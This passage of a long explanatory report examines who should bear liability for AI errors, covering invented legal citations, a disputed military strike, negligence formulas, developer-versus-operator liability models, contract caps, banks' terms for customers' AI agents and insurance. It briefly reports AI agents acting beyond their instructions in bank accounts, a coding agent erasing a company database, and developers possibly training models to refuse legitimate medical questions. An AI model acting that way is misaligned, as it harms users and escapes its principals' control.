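These cases are difficult for the theory of the moral crumple zone. The software made the error and the people closest to it were punished, yet the punishment seems fair. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and, if the case doesn't exist, delete it without anyone else's approval. Schwartz said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases, but he didn't need to understand the program to discover that a decision was missing from the legal databases. He also had weeks to correct the brief after the airline's lawyers questioned it.

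A person is therefore not a moral crumple zone just because an automated system was involved and blame was shared unequally. The term would fit better if a firm told a junior lawyer to use an AI tool and gave her one hour to write a brief that needed a day. It would also fit better if the tool had subtly misdescribed a real case, because she would have to read the whole decision to notice the error. A developer that advertised its legal research tool as free of invented citations would deserve part of the blame for encouraging lawyers to rely on it.

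### The strike on a school in Minab

Responsibility is still disputed for one of the deadliest recent cases, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and it reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in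 this strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Even if a human did approve the strike, that person may not have been able to discover in time that the intelligence was out of date.

### Does personal liability make people check?

Protecting individuals from blame weakens their incentive to check an AI system's output. A lawyer who knew that only her firm would suffer for an invented citation would have less reason to check that her citations were real. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

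Whether this works outside the laboratory depends partly on whether the person can check the system's work. The threat of a fine can get a lawyer to open a database, but it is much less likely to keep a safety driver alert for hours. People are very bad at monitoring a system that seldom fails, and the NTSB notes that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she already risked losing her job if Uber caught her using a phone.

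The effect of personal liability also depends on which mistakes are punished. Courts punish lawyers for accepting false AI output, so more liability could make them check it more carefully. The radiologists in the experiment faced the most blame for rejecting correct output, so more liability could make radiologists more likely to defer to the AI.

It is unclear how well the penalties work, even for lawyers. Manasco thought fines and embarrassment had failed, since so many lawyers were still making the same mistake. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases by the end of 2025. But many more lawyers were using AI by then, and nobody can count the false citations that worried lawyers removed before filing.

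Personal liability can also weaken the pressure on the organisation. If the lender can answer every complaint by disciplining a reviewer, it has less reason to hire an additional one. It is therefore reasonable to hold people responsible for checks they could have made, but hard to justify letting this replace the organisation's own accountability.

### A test for fair blame

To judge whether someone deserves blame for an AI system's error, it helps to ask about their position before the harm occurred:

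- **What could they see?** They needed information that could reveal the error, and not only the system's own conclusion.
- **What could they do?** They needed a way to correct the output or stop the system.
- **What could they refuse?** They needed to be able to turn down an unsafe task without being punished for it. Only after the Tempe crash did Uber introduce a procedure that let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.
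- **How much time did they have?** This means the time left after their other work, including any other cases in the queue.

Blame is fair to the extent that a competent colleague in the same position would probably have avoided the error. Many safety drivers would have lost focus after 73 uneventful trips, but a competent one would not have had a television show playing on a phone. Vasquez therefore deserves more blame for playing the show than for letting her attention drift.

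The same questions apply to managers. Uber's managers could see that drivers were breaking the phone rule, and they had months to put a second person back in the car or stop the tests. Blaming the operator becomes scapegoating when it draws attention away from people who had a better chance to prevent the harm.

When the four reviewers at the invented lender choose their cases at random, 48 wrong rejections a week still stand, or about 12 per reviewer. Nine of a reviewer's 12 are in files she has no time to examine. She has a fair chance of preventing at most the other three, and she deserves blame for those only if most of her colleagues would have spotted them.

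She would be more at fault if she marked the files she hadn't examined as "reviewed", because that would be untrue. But if the lender's software gives her no other way to clear a file from her queue, the lender has made the false record part of her job.

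## Choosing the allocation that prevents the most harm

Whoever expects to pay for an error has a reason to prevent it, so a rule on who pays affects how many errors happen in future as well as who bears the cost of past ones. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the well-known principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This principle doesn't settle how much prevention to expect from them, but American courts have a formula for that.

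### The barge that nobody was watching

The formula comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. Two men working from a tug carelessly adjusted the lines of a row of barges. The barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and had no good excuse for being away.

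In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

Hand didn't think the attendant could have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the two men would have ignored him. But the attendant would have noticed the leak, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner therefore bore none of the collision damage but a third of the damage from the sinking, which its attendant could have prevented. The tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug bore the rest.

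Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that all three terms are hard to measure for AI. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, doctors can't check those patterns by eye, however hard they try. The developer can't inspect billions of parameters line by line either, so B, the burden of precaution, has no obvious value for either party. P, the probability of harm, is uncertain because many failures stay in companies' internal logs or behind confidentiality agreements. L, the size of the loss, may have no clear upper limit, since the same fault can recur wherever the model is in use. Htin warns that courts may then rely on hindsight and treat the accident itself as proof that somebody should have prevented it.

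He would measure a developer's burden as the cost of following a recognised technical standard, and have companies report serious failures to a central database to make P easier to estimate. The database seems clearly useful. The standard would make cases easier to decide, but a developer could follow it fully and still skip a cheap fix it doesn't mention.

### Two precautions for the lender's model

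These problems don't arise in the example of the invented lender because its figures are given. Suppose there are two ways to reduce its wrong rejections, again with invented figures.

The lender could add six reviewers to its four for $9,000 a week, or $1,500 each. That would cut uncorrected wrong rejections from 48 a week to 30. At $2,000 per wrong rejection, preventing those 18 would save $36,000 a week, four times what the new reviewers cost. Under Hand's test, a lender that owed its applicants a duty of care would be negligent not to hire them.

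The developer could retrain the model for $400,000, which would cut wrong rejections from 60 to 30 a week. The lender's original four reviewers would still catch about a fifth of them, leaving 24 uncorrected instead of 48. This would save $48,000 a week, so the retraining would pay for itself in just over eight weeks.

The reviewers cost $500 for each error they prevent. Retraining costs less per prevented error the longer the lender uses the model, reaching $500 after about 33 weeks. If ten similar lenders use the model, the cost reaches $500 in less than four weeks. Htin similarly argues that making a model easier to check can cost the developer less than all its customers together would spend on checking it.

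The more expensive precaution is also worth taking. After the retraining, six more reviewers would still cut uncorrected errors from 24 to 15 a week, saving $18,000 a week at a cost of $9,000. Going further is hard to justify. A second check of every file would need another ten reviewers, at $15,000 a week, and would save only about $15,000 even if they caught half of the errors the first ten had missed. Reasonable care would therefore still leave around 15 wrong rejections a week.

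### What each party does under each rule

Now suppose that the law makes somebody pay $2,000 for every wrong rejection that stands, and that both companies respond only to money.

If only the lender is liable, it hires the six reviewers. A better model would save the lender a further $30,000 a week, but it can't retrain the model itself. It could pay the developer to retrain it if it had a way to confirm that the new model was better. Without such a deal, the developer has no reason to spend $400,000 on retraining.

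If only the developer is liable, it retrains the model, but the lender has no reason to hire more reviewers. The lender could even dismiss its four existing reviewers to save $6,000 a week, and then all 30 remaining errors would go uncorrected. In practice it might keep some reviewers, since it loses a good customer with every wrong rejection.

If the lender and the developer are both liable, the result depends on how they split the cost. After the retraining, the six extra reviewers prevent nine errors a week. A lender that pays half of each loss saves $9,000 a week by hiring them, which is what they cost. If it pays 60%, it saves $10,800 and has a financial reason to hire them. The developer, paying the other 40%, saves $12,000 a week by retraining, so it recovers its $400,000 in about 33 weeks instead of eight.

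| Who is liable | Reviewers | Retrained? | Errors that stand each week | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | 10 | No | 30 | $60,000 |
| Developer only | 0 to 4 | Yes | 24 to 30 | $48,000 to $60,000 |
| Lender 60%, developer 40% | 10 | Yes | 15 | $30,000 |

Sharing works best here, but only if the model stays in use long enough. If the lender planned to replace it after six months, a developer that paid 40% would not retrain it, even though the total benefit of retraining would be well above the cost. This is because each company pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

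A negligence rule could avoid this. If each company were liable only when it skipped a precaution that passed Hand's test, both would have a strong reason to take those precautions. But a judge would need to know all these figures, and the 15 applicants a week whom the lender still wrongly rejected would receive no compensation.

### When buyers can't see how accurate a system is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study the same choice with a mathematical model. It has a developer and an operator, who is an expert such as a doctor or lawyer. A third person, such as a patient, may suffer harm but makes no decisions. Events happen in this order:

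1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the system more accurate than existing technology, and sets a price. Nobody else can see what it spent.
2. The operator sees the price, forms an expectation of the system's accuracy and decides whether to buy it.
3. The system recommends for or against a risky action, such as surgery.
4. The operator decides whether to pay the cost of checking the recommendation.
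5. The operator takes either the risky action or a safe one.

The system's recommendation is always right when it is reliable and right half the time when it hallucinates, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time gives the right answer 90% of the time. Checking exposes some hallucinations and never produces a false alarm. If the patient is harmed, the operator's reputation suffers no matter who pays the compensation, and both companies can afford to pay in full. Most of the results concern actions so risky that a liable operator would not take them without favourable advice.

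If the operator is liable, it checks as much as is best for society, because it bears all the consequences of its choice. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers can't see any improvement and so won't pay more for it.

If the developer is liable, it invests, but less than would be best. The operator behaves worse because it can pass the loss to the developer whenever it follows a favourable recommendation. An operator that cares little about its reputation never checks. One that cares a lot may refuse to use a helpful system because it knows it wouldn't check and fears damage to its reputation.

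De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to check the system, which depends on how reliable the technology already is. In their numerical example, a liable operator ignores a system that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks one that is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and trusts anything better. Developer liability becomes the better rule in the same example once existing technology is reliable about 65% of the time. Between 65% and 89%, a liable operator would still check, but those checks are worth less than the accuracy a liable developer would add.

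So the best rule may change from operator liability to developer liability as AI improves. The percentages come from invented values and shouldn't guide a real regulator. The direction of the change is still interesting because Htin describes roughly the opposite pattern in legal history, in which courts impose strict liability on a new technology and then move towards negligence as they understand its risks better.

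Another result is that better human checking can make a system less accurate, because a liable developer has less reason to prevent errors that somebody else will catch. In the lender's case, retraining saves a fully liable developer $48,000 a week if the lender has four reviewers, but only $30,000 if it has ten.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked the recommendation. This rule encourages checking, but some checks are wasteful because operators make them only to shift the loss to the developer. A court would also have to determine whether a check was real, which would be difficult at a lender where reviewers mark unread files as "reviewed".

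The assumption that buyers cannot see a system's accuracy matters a great deal. If they could, operator liability would produce the right amount of both checking and investment, because operators would pay more for a better system. This is a good argument for independent testing. The lender could do some of it by running the model on old applications with known answers, so the case for making the model's developer liable is somewhat weaker than in theory.

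The theory also fits lending imperfectly. In the theory, the safe action harms nobody, but a lender's cautious choice is to reject the application, which harms the applicant.

### Control, foreseeability and knowledge

In *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Shaik (2026) proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have anticipated that kind of failure, and who knew about the system's limitations when others didn't.

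His example is a robotic arm in a German car factory that miscalculated the position of a component in 2024 and injured a worker. The arm's manufacturer said it had worked within its specifications, and the AI vendor said its vision model had met the accuracy its contract required. The company that installed the system had followed the vendor's guide, and the factory had followed the installer's safety advice. The component's supplier said the part was within tolerance. The insurer's policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors". The worker's claim took 14 months to resolve.

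All of these defences could be true, since each company may have met its own obligations while no one was responsible for the whole system. Shaik's principles take into account facts that the contracts left out. The vendor should pay more if it knew that its model was less reliable with parts at unusual angles and didn't tell the installer, and the factory should pay more if it had seen near misses and kept the arm running.

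A court would need most of these facts to find the cheapest preventer, because a company can't cheaply prevent a failure that it doesn't control or expect. Shaik's approach is more practical when nobody knows the costs. However, the three principles can conflict. In the lender's case, the developer probably knows most about where the model goes wrong, the lender controls the number of reviewers, and both could foresee errors. The principles support making both pay, but they don't show whether the split should be 60/40 or 40/60, which determines whether the lender hires anyone.

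### Strict liability for very large harms

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue supports making AI companies strictly liable for physical injuries. He argues that, of the parties who will respond to liability, AI companies can prevent these injuries at the lowest cost. He adds that consumers have little financial incentive to avoid risky products, and that companies can insure against the injuries that still occur. He rejects strict liability for financial AI, where much of the remaining risk comes from market movements that can hurt every customer at once.

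That reason doesn't apply very well to the lender, because the model's wrong rejections are regular enough for an insurer to price. It would apply better if most lenders used the same model and a single fault affected them all.

The strongest proposals concern disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if a model causes any of the following:

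- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable.

The argument for the bill is that building such models resembles blasting with dynamite. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone hit by rubble from a blast can claim compensation even if the blasters were careful. The law treats blasting this way because it is uncommon and can cause great harm however carefully people do it. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, adds the standard economic point that companies do too much of a risky activity when other people bear the risk.

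Weil also thinks negligence law can't deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that courts can find it careless to release a product at all, as they have with drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He seems right that the law allows this, although a jury would need a lot of confidence to decide that a company should never have released a popular product.

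**Insolvency.** A company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The first three columns below use his figures, and the last two follow from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
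| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, since they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and reduce expected harm by $1.8 billion. But the developer can lose only the $5 billion it has, so the basic measures are cheapest for it.

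Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer can avoid liability and keep its assets. His figures partly support this. If a jury would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer is better off with them, because they cost it $50 million and remove its liability, while the basic measures cost it $60 million. But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive measures, the developer would still be better off choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

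*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the damage anyway. Small companies reach that point with much smaller harms than large ones do. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI legal services, whose providers are often young companies with little money.

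Strict liability can discourage useful development because a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but earns only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used the answer to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse, and many people with good reasons to ask would get no help. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to block that answer, and that a subsidy for each useful capability would be very hard to run.

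The institute's bill avoids some of this because it covers only very large harms. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) attributes to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier the concern that state liability rules would hurt smaller developers. The bill helps with this concern because it applies only to developers that have used an enormous amount of computing power to train a model.

But the 100 deaths can add up over twelve months and across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly contribute to that many deaths through scattered medical errors, so its developer might still have a reason to make it refuse medical questions. Limiting the bill to single events, or to deaths with a common cause, would fit its purpose better.

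Strict liability can also make developers pay for other people's mistakes. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university should be liable, and the developer only if it had some reason to expect carelessness.

The bill exempts deployers from the liability it creates, though they could still be liable under other laws. It also cancels any contract in which a deployer promises to cover the developer's liability under the bill. The institute justifies this by arguing that developers use such contracts to push liability onto customers who can't properly test the models. The argument is persuasive when the deployer is a small business, but much less so when it is an electricity company that connects a general-purpose model to its grid without safeguards. A better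 rule might let victims collect from the developer and then let the developer recover some of the money from a careless deployer.

Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but making it easier to prove. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as stealing money or encouraging a user's suicide, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. A court might even require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. This would help victims who can't see what happened inside the company, and careful developers would still have a defence.

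He does not think any liability rule is enough for the largest risks. A developer that tests its model for dangers creates records that a claimant can use against it in court, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage such testing. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is harmed.

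## Moving the cost by contract and by insurance

The law determines who is liable to the person an AI error harms, but companies can change who ultimately pays. A contract can require the developer to reimburse the lender, or the reverse, and either company can insure against some of the loss.

### Who a contract binds

In an indemnity, one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses, and a liability cap limits what one party can owe another. Neither takes away an outsider's claim, because the outsider never agreed to the contract.

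Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool and agrees that the developer will never owe it more than a year's fees. The cap limits only what the hospital can recover from the developer, so an injured patient who has a claim against the developer can still sue for her whole loss. A cap can still hurt a patient indirectly. If her only valid claim is against a small clinic that has given up most of its own claim against the developer, there may be too little money to pay her.

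Some laws also limit what companies can agree to with each other or with customers. Colorado bans some indemnities for discrimination, and the EU's new product rules prevent a manufacturer from contracting out of its liability to an injured person.

Contracts are harder to match up when there are several suppliers. The retailer whose AI system forecasts too little demand before Christmas, for example, may have a contract with the application's supplier but none with the developer of the model inside it. If the supplier accepts up to $1 million of the retailer's losses and the developer accepts only $50,000 of the supplier's, the supplier could be left with $950,000 of a loss that the model caused. Clyde & Co expect developers of foundation models to try to exclude losses from a customer's particular use, and to make the customer responsible for testing and oversight.

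### What AI developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers broadly similar standard terms in 2025. Both left customers to decide whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it before use. Anthropic supplied its outputs "as is", meaning without any promise about their quality. Both companies excluded indirect losses, such as lost profits, and generally capped other liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a business that had paid $3,000 for a year's use could recover no more than $3,000 for a wrong answer, even if the answer cost it $5 million.

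OpenAI's terms for individual users went further on decisions like the lender's. They prohibited using output about a person to make important decisions about them, including credit decisions.

Both developers did accept some copyright risk. They promised to defend paying business customers against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property, and to pay the resulting award. The main exclusions covered:

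- material that the customer put into the system
- output that the customer had changed or combined with something else
- infringement that the customer knew about or should have known about
- trademark claims over the way the customer used the output in business.

OpenAI also excluded customers who had ignored or switched off its filters, citations or safety features, and Anthropic excluded patent claims over inventions in the output.

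These exclusions can decide ordinary cases. If an advertising agency asks for an original jingle and the model reproduces protected lyrics, the agency has a good claim to the indemnity. If the agency pastes in a competitor's jingle and asks for something similar, it probably has none. If it rewrites two lines of the model's jingle before broadcasting it, the developer can argue that the changes caused the infringement.

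Developers have good reason to cover copyright claims before they cover wrong answers. They choose the training data, and a dispute over it affects all their customers similarly. The cost of a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it, which the developer can't see. But that is a poor reason to refuse to cover a fault that would harm any customer, such as a medical model that confuses milligrams with micrograms.

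For a lender, a copyright indemnity is almost worthless. Nobody's copyright is infringed when a model wrongly rejects a loan application.

### A $1.5 million settlement

Suppose 750 applicants do have a valid claim for their wrong rejections, and the invented lender settles with them for $1.5 million, or $2,000 each. An arbitrator then finds the developer 60% at fault and the lender 40%. The lender pays the developer $120,000 a year for the model, and their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. (All of these figures are invented.)

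Without the cap, the developer would owe the lender $900,000, and the lender would bear the other $600,000. With the cap, the developer pays $120,000, and the lender, which was 40% at fault, bears $1.38 million, or 92% of the loss. Tripling the cap would still leave the lender with $1.14 million. The developer would pay its full share only if the cap were at least seven and a half years' fees.

The developer has a reasonable argument for some cap. If there were a 10% chance of such a settlement each year, the developer's uncapped share would cost it $90,000 a year on average, or three quarters of what the lender pays. The cap reduces that average to $12,000. To give up the cap, the developer would want at least $78,000 a year more in fees, and probably extra for the risk of a bad year.

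The lender might find that price worth paying, but it has little idea whether the true chance is 10% or 1%. The developer can judge this better because it has seen its own test results and other customers' complaints. If the developer refuses to raise the cap at any price, that may be a bad sign about the model, or it may just mean that the developer couldn't afford to pay.

The cap also weakens the developer's reason to prevent errors. Retraining the model would cost $400,000, and under a 60/40 split of liability it would save the developer more than that if the lender kept the model long enough. But if the cap limits the developer's total liability to this lender to one year's fees, retraining can save it at most $120,000 in payments to the lender. The developer would need several customers with similar claims to recover the cost of retraining. So even if a legislature chose a split that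 encouraged both companies to take care, a standard cap could undo much of that effect.

The cap wouldn't protect the developer if the applicants sued it directly and had a valid claim. This is one reason for a developer to also ask the lender for an indemnity.

### Clauses worth negotiating

Small customers usually have to accept a developer's standard terms. A lender that buys a specialised model, or spends a lot on a general-purpose one, has more room to negotiate.

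| Clause | Who usually wants it | Why the other side resists |
|---|---|---|
| A promised error rate on an agreed set of test applications | Lender | The lender's real applicants may differ from the test set, and may change over time |
| A higher cap for claims by outsiders | Lender | One settlement could cost the developer several years' fees |
| An indemnity for discrimination that the model causes, where the law allows it | Lender | The lender sets the approval threshold and supervises the reviewers |
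| Notice before the model changes, and time on the old version | Lender | Keeping old versions running costs money and can delay security fixes |
| Access to logs and test results after an error | Lender | The records may contain trade secrets, and the lender could use them in a claim |
| Proof that the developer has insurance | Lender | Premiums are expensive, and suitable cover may be hard to find |
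| A list of permitted uses | Developer | The lender could lose its protection because one employee used the model for something else |
| A duty to review every output | Developer | The lender may not have enough staff to do it |
| Control over the defence and settlement of claims | Developer | The developer may want to fight a case that the lender would rather settle quietly |

Parties negotiating over money may give too little attention to the duty to review every output. If the lender's four reviewers properly check only 480 of the 1,200 rejections the model recommends each week, the lender breaches that duty 720 times a week. The developer could use the breach to contest an indemnity or bring its own claim. The lender would do better to promise only as many checks as its staff can carry out.

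A promised error rate is useful only if the lender gets something when the developer misses it. A refund of one month's fees would give the lender $10,000. The lender might prefer the right to end the contract early, so that it could stop using a bad model.

### The banks and their customers' AI agents

Companies also use contracts to assign AI losses to individuals, who can rarely negotiate. In October and November 2026, several large American banks told customers that they would bear the losses if an outside AI agent made a mistake in their accounts.

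An agent can reach a bank account in two main ways. The first is through a company such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other services. Users of Muse, a personal agent Meta launched in September, can share their balances and transactions with it this way (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The second is to sign in with the customer's own username and password, which may let the agent move money.

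On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let in just any outside agent, because that was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Executives on the call said that customers could be liable if an agent using their login details did something they didn't want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They also said that the bank was working on a safer way to let agents in. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks agents it catches using customers' login details but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers.

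Citi and Bank of America also imposed limits. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America intended to keep its restrictions while it worked out who is liable for payments an AI system authorises. The bank wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account.

Some of the banks' worries had already come true, if the people who spoke to Axios were right. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 22 October that major banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, usually because the customers had shared their login details. Some of the agents seemed to be acting independently of their instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had broken in. But the sources were anonymous, Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Reuters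 could not immediately confirm the report.

Six banks then changed their terms or warned their customers. The table relies mainly on Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, and on Wikitree's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). The Wikitree article is in Korean and draws on other outlets' readings of the terms.

| Bank | Date in 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Changed its terms so that customers who let in an outside AI agent bear all the losses, even from unintended actions |
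| Bank of America | 27 October | Warned customers not to give AI agents their login details |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | Changed its terms to treat everything an agent does with a customer's login as authorised |
| PNC | 18 November | Changed its terms to disclaim responsibility for agents that customers let in |
| Citizens | Week of 16 November | Emailed customers that they answer for whatever an AI assistant does |
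| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Changed its terms to treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own |

Under Citi's change, if the login details leak from the agent to somebody else, Citi treats that person's actions as authorised too.

Wells Fargo's change attracted attention because it requires a customer who stops using an agent to withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof of having done so and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains liable until the bank hears about the withdrawal. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see it happen. That is a good reason to require notice but a weaker reason to require proof, since the customer's message should be enough for the bank to block the agent.

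Wells Fargo's notice to customers describes the change in milder terms than the contract does. The notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The contract clause, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), says that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

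Much of this was already in the banks' terms. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, made customers responsible for everything their human representatives did in an account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". Before the November change, Citi's *Terms & Conditions* treated any access with valid login details as authorised, whoever was using them. The banks have extended a rule for trusted relatives and employees to software that may handle many more transactions and is much harder to supervise.

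### What US law allows the banks to do

The Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms apply only as far as the law allows, so a bank can't make a transfer authorised just by calling it authorised. For consumer accounts, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, implemented by Regulation E. When a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the customer generally owes no more than $50 if she reports the loss within two business days. The Act also voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it.

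These protections cover only unauthorised transfers. If a customer gives someone access to her account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank they no longer are. Official guidance applies this rule even when the person goes beyond what she allowed. The guidance mentions family members and co-workers but not AI agents, and Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether the rule covers AI agents.

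Consider three ways a customer could lose $4,000 after giving an agent her login details to pay her bills.

1. The agent pays a fake invoice. If the agent is like a co-worker with access, the transfer is authorised and the customer bears the loss. She doesn't gain much by arguing that software can't be a "person" under the regulation. An unauthorised transfer has to come from a person other than the consumer, so the bank could reply that the agent was only her tool and that she made the payment herself.
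2. She tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but it makes another payment the next day. She now has a much better case, since her notice ended the agent's authority. A bank that refused to refund her only because she hadn't kept proof of cancelling the agent's access would probably be demanding more than the law does.
3. A hacker steals her details from the company that runs the agent and empties her account. She never gave the hacker access, so this looks like an ordinary unauthorised transfer. Citi's clause would treat it as authorised, and this seems to be the part of the new terms that is most likely to fail in court.

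Small businesses have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Courts may get few chances to rule on the Wells Fargo clause, because the bank's agreement sends most disputes to arbitration and waives class actions.

Lawyers say in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that AI agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is scrutinising bank terms that make customers bear the losses their AI agents cause.

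### Who could prevent the loss

The delegation argument partly supports the banks. The customer chose the agent, gave it access and gained from using it, whereas the bank may not have known about it. If banks had to refund every bad payment an agent made, customers would have less reason to choose a reliable agent.

But the customer can't do much once the agent has her password, because the password usually gives it all the access she has. The bank can offer a connection that only shows balances, set a spending limit or ask her to approve each payment. Hong describes a German bank, Scalable Capital, that lets customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to set up trades. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A bank that offers a safe connection has a strong case for making customers who ignore it bear the loss. The case is weaker if the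 bank offers only a ban and a disclaimer, since some customers will share their passwords anyway.

Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. The security concerns may still be valid, but this is a reason to check whether a bank restricts agents' ability to move money more than safety requires. The dispute continues an older one, in which banks objected to financial apps that copied data from customers' accounts. American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* describes two of the same banks asking one such company to get its data through an approved channel instead.

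The banks' new terms largely leave out the company behind the agent. A customer who has to bear the $4,000 loss could claim it from that company, but its own terms may cap its liability. Meta is developing a standard that would let an agent identify itself to businesses and show that it has the customer's permission. If banks adopted a similar standard, they could tell agents from thieves, and a customer could cancel an agent's access and have her bank see the change.

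### Which ordinary policies might pay

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes others, up to a limit. It therefore doesn't help rejected applicants who have no valid legal claim against the lender.

Most businesses bought their current types of insurance policy with risks other than AI in mind. Clyde & Co list five types that AI errors could affect. The examples and likely disputes below are illustrations.

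| Policy | An AI error it might cover | What the insurer might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | A warehouse robot injures a visitor | Little, unless the policy excludes AI, but it rarely covers purely financial losses |
| Professional indemnity | An accountant passes on a wrong AI answer and a client overpays tax | Whether the software's work was part of the insured service |
| Product liability | A faulty AI-controlled heater starts a fire | Whether the fault was in a product or in a separate software service |
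| Cyber | An agent deletes a customer's data | Whether there was a security failure if the agent had valid access |
| Technology errors and omissions | A developer's model fails and its customer loses sales | Whether the developer had guaranteed a result, which many policies exclude |

The PocketOS incident shows why the wording of a cyber policy matters. The coding agent that erased the company's database used a valid access token, and no outside attacker was involved. A policy that covered accidental deletion might pay for restoring the data, while one that required an intrusion might not.

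The invented lender would probably claim first on its professional indemnity policy. Suppose that policy covers the applicants' settlement, up to a limit of $1 million. After recovering $120,000 from the developer, the lender still has $1.38 million to cover. Ignoring any deductible, the insurer pays $1 million and the lender pays the remaining $380,000.

The insurer might then want to recover its money from the developer, which was 60% at fault. But an insurer that takes over a policyholder's claim generally gets no greater rights than the policyholder had, and the developer has already paid everything it owes under the cap. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask about the lender's contracts before it sets a price, and it may charge a higher premium if the lender has agreed to a low cap.

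### Exclusions for AI

Many older policies don't mention AI, so a business can argue that they cover an AI error like any other accident. Insurers have begun writing policies that rule out this argument.

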